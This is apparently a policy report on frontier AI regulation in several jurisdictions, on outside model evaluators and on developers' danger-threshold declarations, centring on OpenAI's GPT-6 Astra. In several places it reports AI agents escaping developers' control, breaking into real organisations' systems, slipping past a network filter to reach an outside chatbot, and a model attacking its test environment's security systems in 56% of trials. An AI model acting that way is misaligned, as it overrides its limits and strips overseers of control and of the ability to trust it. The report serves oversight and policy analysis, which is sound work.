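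California's lawsuit against OpenAI is probably not an attempt to collect SB 53 penalties. Press accounts of the case don't mention SB 53, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. The complaint could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful business practice. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum penalty.

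Bonta may have preferred the older laws because they offer more than a civil penalty, which is all that SB 53's enforcement clause provides. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Under the older laws, the state also doesn't have to prove that the break-in met SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

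OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on the claims.

The case has already made public information that SB 53 would have kept confidential. IBTimes UK, citing the complaint, reports that agents escaped OpenAI's control more than 80 times in tests, by the company's own count. The figure counts escapes, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office added that the full extent is unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. Even with a subpoena, the state, like the European Commission, depends largely on what the company has noticed and chosen to disclose.

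### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The act uses California's thresholds. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so a developer should be able to publish one set of documents for both states.

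New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, compared with 15 days in California. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to the governor's statement in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. Large developers must also send quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. State guidance sets the deadlines for these summaries, while California lets developers propose their own.

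New York has created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within its Department of Financial Services, to administer these requirements. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that DIGIT must publish an annual report that summarises incidents, comments on the safety of frontier models and recommends changes to the Act. DIGIT can also make rules, so it could eventually ask for more detail than California does.

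New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Chip Dispatch describes the RAISE Act as having taken effect, but the duties to publish and report don't begin until January. The state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

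New York's register of frontier developers seems to be a list of companies, unlike the list of models that the EU has yet to publish. Judging by Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the disclosure statement covers a company's owners and three contacts for official inquiries. The register should help the state find whom to call after an incident, but it won't show which models exist or whether anyone has tested them.

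New York also has a body that could produce its own test results. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new $55 million centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The centre opened only in November, and its value to the public record will depend on which models developers let it test and how much it publishes.

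Illinois has the strongest requirement for outside checks. Its SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 with duties similar to California's, and requires annual independent audits from 2028. For outside checks, California's SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it uses third parties, though the state passed laws on AI auditors in September 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

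Gallagher doubts that audits will achieve much while companies write the rules that auditors check. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass. This is a good objection to relying on audits alone. But an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have established within days whether the company ever assigned Astra a loss-of-control tier. Audits would be worth having to answer questions like that, even if the frameworks didn't change.

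### Where the duties are weaker

The United States has no federal equivalent of these state laws. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is a voluntary public promise, so a company that ignored it would not be breaking the law.

South Korea's requirements come closest to those of the EU and California. Under its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of their most powerful systems, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. This duty applies to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, subject to further conditions. The Act doesn't require developers to publish the results.

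The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests many of them with the developers' agreement, but developers can legally refuse.

China has binding filing rules, but they apply mainly to services. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a company must complete a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. A company may therefore have to register a chatbot with modest abilities but not a far more capable model that it uses only for research. The authorities publish an official list of registered services, which the EU does not have. The assessment mostly covers unlawful content and the handling of data.

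China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of control and misuse for weapons, but it is guidance and does not require developers to report whether a particular model has reached a dangerous level of capability. A Chinese model can therefore be on the official list even if no government has asked whether it could help someone make a weapon.

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | What is filed | With whom | What is public |
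|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force | A large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model | Transparency report, under a published framework | Nobody; the developer posts both on its website | Both documents, with redactions |
| California, in force | A large developer assesses catastrophic risk from internal use | Summary, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
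| California, in force | A critical safety incident | Incident report within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual totals, from 2027 |
| New York, from January 2027 | As in California, plus operating in the state as a large developer | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; also registration | DIGIT | Frameworks, transparency reports and an annual state report |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | State authorities | Safety frameworks and transparency reports |
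| United States, federal | None in law; a voluntary accord | Nothing required | Nobody | Whatever companies choose to publish |
| South Korea, in force | 10^26 operations, with further conditions | Results of risk assessment and reduction | Ministry of Science and ICT | No duty to publish the results |
| United Kingdom | None in law | Nothing required | Nobody | Whatever developers and the AI Security Institute choose to publish |
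| China, in force | A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Cyberspace Administration | Names of registered services |

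## Which models do outside evaluators test?

Outside evaluators test models that a company agrees to share before release, or models that anyone can buy or download afterwards. No law in force requires developers to give every new model to an outside tester. The best known evaluators are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and METR. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the research academy CAICT and the safety organisation Concordia AI do similar work.

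### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needs developers' agreement to test models before release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows how quickly models have improved in chemistry and biology, cyberattack, and autonomy. In late 2023, models completed hour-long software tasks less than 5% of the time, and the best now do so more than 40% of the time. In 2025, models began to complete hacking tasks that usually require ten years' experience. In chemistry and biology, they outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment went wrong.

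The report's charts follow the best model so far in each area. They show a minister how far the technology has come, but a buyer can't use them to look up a particular product.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists at least nine outside testers for one leading developer. AISI and CAISI both tested cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and tried to get past the safeguards. Private testers had narrower jobs. For example, SecureBio tested for biological risk, and Apollo Research looked for covert and deceptive behaviour. Evaluators could publish their findings independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted them.

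Such testing can still expose real problems, and a company that invites nine outside groups takes some risk. But the company chooses the testers and sees the findings before the public does. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading developers' frameworks still sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits".

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, can test an open-weight model without an invitation from its developer. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek V4-Pro on cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It published the results on 1 May (CAISI, 2026).

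The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five subjects, which CAISI had committed to in advance. To combine them, it borrowed a method from the study of school exams, in which each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times V4-Pro's. CAISI concluded that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with models only two months old.

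Only one of the nine benchmarks directly measured a dangerous skill. It contains 285 difficult hacking challenges, and CAISI estimated from a sample that V4-Pro would solve 32%, compared with 46% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. The other benchmarks covered software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI did not report testing whether the model could help with biological or chemical weapons, so anyone keeping a careful record would list V4-Pro as tested for cyberattack skills and leave the weapons entry empty.

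The published work of CAISI, which is part of NIST, covers Chinese competition as well as dangerous capabilities. NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST says CAISI has also agreed to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI.

Some American testing will never be made public. A June 2026 executive order began a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, which is voluntary for companies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this process as contested and incomplete, and finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation.

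### METR

METR explains its choice of models more fully than the government institutes do. On the page where it tracks results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says that it tries to test notable releases and gives priority to tests that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. It also tests some models to answer a research question or out of curiosity. METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

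Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it completed about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

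To measure a horizon, METR first tries the model on a small set of tasks and picks the software tools that suit the model. It then makes six attempts at each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need repair, and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. For an open-weight model, METR must also find a hosting company that runs it correctly and doesn't store any of the private test questions.

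METR's policy is to publish a result once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate. On 2 September 2026, the newest model on its time-horizon page was Claude Mythos Preview. METR added it on 8 May and warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The page also listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

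METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published the evaluation, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new METR results for public models. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. If these results hold, outside evaluators won't be able to hand their own work over to the models soon.

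METR got its deepest access at Anthropic, where it worked from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw data on training and computing power, interviewed staff and reviewed results for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but was very uncertain about that share.

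This finding is directly relevant to automated AI research, one of the dangers for which developers set thresholds. But Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR acknowledges that readers must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that three of the models had only the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, so outsiders may not be able to match the findings to products Anthropic sells later.

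### Testing in China

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, does not test models itself. Launched in February 2025, it is a coalition of universities and research bodies that represents China in international discussions and advises the government. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found few signs that it would take on domestic work such as independent evaluation. Several members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, do test models, though Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

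The most relevant study is the Shanghai laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers 18 models available by 10 July 2025. The laboratory chose them to include small and large models, old and new versions, and models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Thirteen are open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral, and five are closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

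The laboratory sorted the models into zones using two lines. A yellow line is an early warning, and a model beyond it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. None of the models crossed a red line, which marks an intolerable risk at which the developer should suspend development or release.

| Risk area | What the tests examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Breaking into servers, and turning a flaw into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
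| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, refusals, and finding errors in laboratory protocols | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, and deliberately doing badly in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow the developer's goal while pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
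| Self-replication | Copying its own weights and software to other machines | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several AI agents working together on fraud | No zone assigned |

The Shanghai test for AI research looked for hidden goals, whereas Western developers use that heading for a model's skill at improving AI. A model could therefore be excellent at AI research and still be in the green zone.

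The study also can't show that the most capable models of mid-2025 were short of the red lines, because it left out OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both were available before the cut-off and stronger than their makers' models in the sample. The biology result is the most useful, because the laboratory said plainly that it could not rule out the yellow zone and that a firmer claim would need more detailed work. The laboratory also found that safety scores for cyberattack, persuasion and collusion were gradually worse in newer models.

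AI45Lab, which publishes the laboratory's framework, has since released a newer edition, F1.5, which it describes as an incremental update. Anyone relying on the 2025 zones for a current decision should check them against F1.5.

CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry, tests models from companies that sign up. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAICT planned to run its 2026 tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results. In July 2025, CAICT published ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, with two rated as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable.

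Those ratings are hard to compare with a developer's capability threshold. CAICT's tests include harmful content and resistance to manipulation, so a model may be rated "high risk" because it refuses too few harmful requests rather than because it has dangerous capabilities. CAICT also anonymises most of its reported results. For example, it found that harmful outputs from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to induce them, but it did not name the model.

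Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform comes closer to a running record of severe risks. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, tracked cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia runs the same tests on every company's models, so readers can compare developers without having to reconcile their different thresholds.

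Concordia AI launched a second version of its platform on 19 July 2026. It announced in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In May it had reported better safeguards against misuse but little progress on loss of control. When Concordia finds that a model has crossed a threshold, that is an outside monitor's view and does not oblige the developer to act.

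### Who has tested the models of 2026

The table lists some of the main models released since January 2026, with the public results from AISI, CAISI and METR. "Nothing found" means only that we found no public results.

| Model | Weights | AISI | CAISI | METR, before its November update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | Nothing found | Published, as a comparison model | Published |
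| GPT-5.3-Codex | Closed | Nothing found | Nothing found | Published |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | Nothing found | Nothing found | Published |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | Nothing found | Published for the mini version only | Published |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | Nothing found | Nothing found | Published, for an early version |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | Nothing found | Published | Nothing found |
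| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Open | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | Nothing found | Published, as a comparison model | No time horizon by September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | Nothing found | Nothing found | No time horizon by September |
| Grok 4.3 | Closed | Nothing found | Nothing found | No time horizon by September |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
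| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Nothing found | Nothing found | Published |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | Published | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Closed | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |

AISI has almost certainly done more testing than its column shows. For instance, it has very probably tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, since the hacking abilities of both models led European officials to seek access to versions of them. The METR column may also be out of date for models released before November.

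The one published AISI result in the table is narrow. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* cites an AISI time-horizon estimate of 30 minutes for Astra on mathematics when the model can't write out its reasoning. Independent researchers ran a broader set of tasks for that post and got a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes. The AISI figure helps show how much a model can work out without readable reasoning, but it doesn't measure whether Astra can help make a weapon.

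No cell in the table records testing that an evaluator has acknowledged without publishing a result. The closest case is Anthropic's three codenamed models, which the table omits because they were unreleased. METR reviewed Anthropic's results for these models but could publish little of the evidence.

The table has no column for the Chinese evaluators because every row would say "no result found under the model's name". For CAICT, this is partly because it anonymises its results. Concordia follows many developers, so its July update probably scored several of the models.

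Nine of the table's 15 rows have at least one published result, and eight of those nine are for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. This is partly because access is voluntary and these companies already work with outside testers. An evaluator with a small staff will also test the leading models first. All five 2026 models that METR had added to its tracker by September came from the same three companies. METR doesn't exclude Chinese developers, since it tested DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models in 2025, but it hadn't added any of their 2026 models by September.

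Open-weight models should be the easiest to cover, because anyone can download and test them without the developer's permission. CAISI's work on V4-Pro shows that such a test can be quick and can correct a developer's flattering account of its own model. But the test comes after the release, when copies can no longer be recalled if it finds a serious danger. GLM-5.2 and V4-Flash also show that permission isn't the only obstacle, since someone still has to decide that a model is worth two weeks of work.

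Early access shortens the delay before a result appears. METR added OpenAI's o4-mini to its tracker on 16 April 2025, the date in the model's version name, so it must have tested the model beforehand. It added Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly eight weeks after Google released it. The time horizon of leading models has recently doubled about every four months, and at that pace it would have grown by more than a third in those eight weeks. CAICT's summer schedule could leave a longer gap, because a model released in August would not be tested for almost a year unless CAICT runs another round.

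Evaluators in different countries also use some of the same software. CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory both used Inspect, a free testing framework that AISI built. METR has released its own platform, Hawk, which at least one government unit uses. Shared tools make results easier to compare and save each group from building its own. However, a fault in one tool could distort several sets of results.

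### How testing was cut back in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July and has since resumed them. Its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the halt and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

The halt was justified, because no evaluator should measure a model's hacking ability by letting it attack strangers. But it also prevented outside testers who needed Anthropic's help from adding to the record on cyberattack capabilities, just after the incidents had shown why that record mattered. Other outside work continued, and METR began its review inside the company less than three weeks after the halt started.

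OpenAI went further in late September, after an agent in a training run got round a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the company was pausing training, evaluation and other use of its most capable models with tools, which let a model run code, browse the web or operate other programs. Without tools, a tester can still ask a model questions about pathogens, but can't properly test whether it can carry out a cyberattack or work alone for hours. The pause therefore stopped the tests most relevant to the summer's incidents.

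OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, and it has evidently resumed at least some of this work. On 17 November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports scores on multi-step assignments and analysis of real spreadsheets. OpenAI could hardly have produced those scores without letting the models use tools. But it doesn't appear to have announced a general end to the pause, or said whether outside evaluators can again run such tests on its most capable unreleased models.

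## Which models have been declared over a threshold?

By early December 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have declared one of their models over a danger threshold. Google had reported a Gemini model at a warning level below its threshold.

The table lists the main declarations and two near misses, but omits the many releases that probably kept their predecessors' ratings. In the "Basis" column, "precaution" means a precautionary designation. A secondary source is someone else's account of what the developer published.

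| Date | Model | Risk area and level | Basis | Main safeguards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | CBRN: ASL-3 protections | Precaution | Filters that block dangerous answers, tighter security for the weights | Developer |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Biology and chemistry: High | Precaution | OpenAI's safeguards for High biological risk | Developer |
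| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking (OpenAI) | Biology and chemistry: High | Precaution | As for ChatGPT agent | Developer |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Cyberattack: High | Precaution | Refusals, filters, detection of misuse | Partly secondary |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Cyberattack: alert threshold, below the critical level | Reached | Existing measures stay active | Secondary |
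| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Chemistry and biology: below CB-2 | Judged below | Not confirmed | Secondary |
| By August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Cyberattack: High | Reached | Adds filters that read the model's internal activity | Developer |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Cyberattack: Critical | Reached | Live monitoring, advanced hacking work only for vetted users | Developer |
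| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Biology and chemistry: High | Precaution | Refusals, filters, exceptions for vetted laboratories | Developer |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI) | Cyberattack, and biology and chemistry: High | Unclear | As for GPT-5.6 | Developer |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Chemistry and biology: CB-1, below CB-2 | Reached | Not confirmed | Secondary |
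| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | Cyberattack: Critical | Reached | Vetted customers only | Secondary |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (OpenAI) | Cyberattack: Critical | Reached | Tighter default limits than GPT-6 Astra | Secondary |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (OpenAI) | Biology and chemistry: High | Unclear | Refusals and filters | Secondary |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | AI self-improvement: High | Reached | Stronger isolation, and a central system that can stop the model's tasks | Secondary |

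In every row, the developer judged its own model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that an internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review a determination and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" oversee it, which leaves open whether either body looks at every rating. Before Astra's release, the advisory group made a recommendation about the safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient.

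Google's entry comes from ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents. Google has since made such warnings more formal. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" to its framework, according to an update to an older post (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model at one of these levels triggers a proportionate assessment and safeguards, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but is still below the level Google calls critical.

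Anthropic's 2026 entries depend on CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated version of that threshold among recent policy changes. Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 may therefore both be "below CB-2" under different definitions.

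All the threshold crossings that became public between October and early December involved OpenAI models. There appears to be no public declaration for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, announced at the end of September, or for any Chinese developer's model. DeepSeek's short-lived policy on open weights set out levels and red lines, but DeepSeek did not say that any model had crossed one.

### Precautions that look like findings

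The earliest declarations give little information about what the models could do. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 standard, a set of protections against sophisticated non-state attackers, to Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes preparations that began before the company had a model that needed the protections. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its policy required the higher standard if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet shown that the model was far enough below it, so this uncertainty was enough to require the standard.

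OpenAI took the same approach two months later with ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI said in the system card that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It used the same wording for gpt-5-thinking in August.

Press coverage can omit this uncertainty. Fortune (2025) reported that the High classification of ChatGPT agent "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. That accurately describes the threshold, but OpenAI had not concluded that the model met it.

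A developer's own summary can cause the same mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says near the start of its safety assessment that Astra "reaches" the High level for biology and chemistry, but the detailed section says only that OpenAI is treating the model as High as a precaution.

| Test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | OpenAI's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
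| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Counted this way, Astra exceeds the threshold on three of the four tests. But Astra refused about 16 of the 60 questions on the multiple-choice test, and it exceeds the threshold there only if it would have got about 10 of those right. OpenAI also thinks that this test and the one on unpublished protocols may be saturated. Without those two, Astra is above the threshold on one test and below it on the other. OpenAI says that further studies in real laboratories may change its conclusion.

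The evidence that Astra is below Critical in biology is more consistent. OpenAI used four tests of biological design, three of them new and based on unpublished experiments, and Astra scored below the cutoff on all four. On one, in which a model predicts how mutations change a human protein, it scored 0.40 against a cutoff of 0.60. OpenAI calls the cutoffs preliminary and set those for the new tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

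The table lists two of OpenAI's biology ratings as "unclear" because the wording doesn't establish whether they were precautions or findings. OpenAI said it was "treating" GPT-6 Sol and Luna as High, its usual phrase for a precaution. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the later card as saying that both GPT-6.2 models "meet" the High threshold. Given the two descriptions of Astra, the word "meet" is not reliable proof of a finding.

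### How OpenAI came to rate Astra as Critical

Astra's cyber rating is the clearest case of a model moving from "not ruled out" to "reached". On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level, based on tests over the previous few days and experts' assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. This was in effect a precautionary designation, although OpenAI didn't use the term. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary.

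OpenAI made the designation in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September, 25 days after its warning. To be rated Critical, a model must be able either to exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or to carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal.

OpenAI first used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra got a perfect score, but may have relied partly on memory. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI then built a similar test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.

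The most direct evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI gave Astra the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. Experts supervised the work but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a web browser, but the experts found that the build it attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

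Results from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, fit the definition less well. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular and OpenAI may have meant different things by "hardened", or OpenAI may have let Astra work for longer.

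OpenAI describes successful attacks on one browser and one operating system, which is weak public evidence for "many" critical systems. OpenAI may have more evidence that it can't publish until the flaws are fixed. Designating Astra Critical was still the right decision, because Astra did without guidance what skilled attackers do, and missing a Critical model would be much worse than wrongly declaring one.

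### What the rating says about the product people use

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring it Critical. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that only a limited set of organisations had access at first, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes the version they got as limited to defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security.

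The system card shows how much the safeguards change. Daybreak Blue is a level of access for security professionals whom OpenAI has vetted.

| Share of tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Sol, default | Astra, default | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 2.4% | 90% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences | 8% | 7.4% | 66% | 76.9% |

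Under the default limits, the more dangerous model therefore writes fewer exploits than its predecessor. OpenAI repeated this pattern in November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra turned recent browser flaws into working attacks in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI had tightened the default limits so much that the new models were less useful than the old one even for cybersecurity work that the company allows.

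A Critical rating therefore describes what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, stole the weights or took over a vetted user's account. It is almost no guide to what the product will do for an ordinary customer. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. The rest got past the model, though the public product has further filters. OpenAI also found new tricks that got the model to help with exploits, and says it has addressed them. Four outside firms found no tricks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

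The rating also doesn't measure whether the model would attack anyone on its own initiative. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks in a simulation and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, rated only High, tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI later added a caution to the card that finding no failures in its tests doesn't show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

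One rating can cover several products with very different limits. OpenAI offers a default version and Daybreak Blue, and applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky. It also sells GPT-6 Cyber, a model made to find and exploit flaws, to selected customers in a tier called Daybreak Red. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to help develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. GPT-6 Cyber and the ordinary GPT-6 Astra have the same rating, so a record that omits the level of access would make them look equally dangerous to release.

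### Why the most careful developers look the most dangerous

Eleven of the table's 15 rows are OpenAI's. It would be a mistake to conclude that OpenAI makes most of the dangerous models. The number of crossings a developer declares depends on how it tests and what it publishes:

expected declarations = models over the threshold × share tested × share of those that the tests catch × share published

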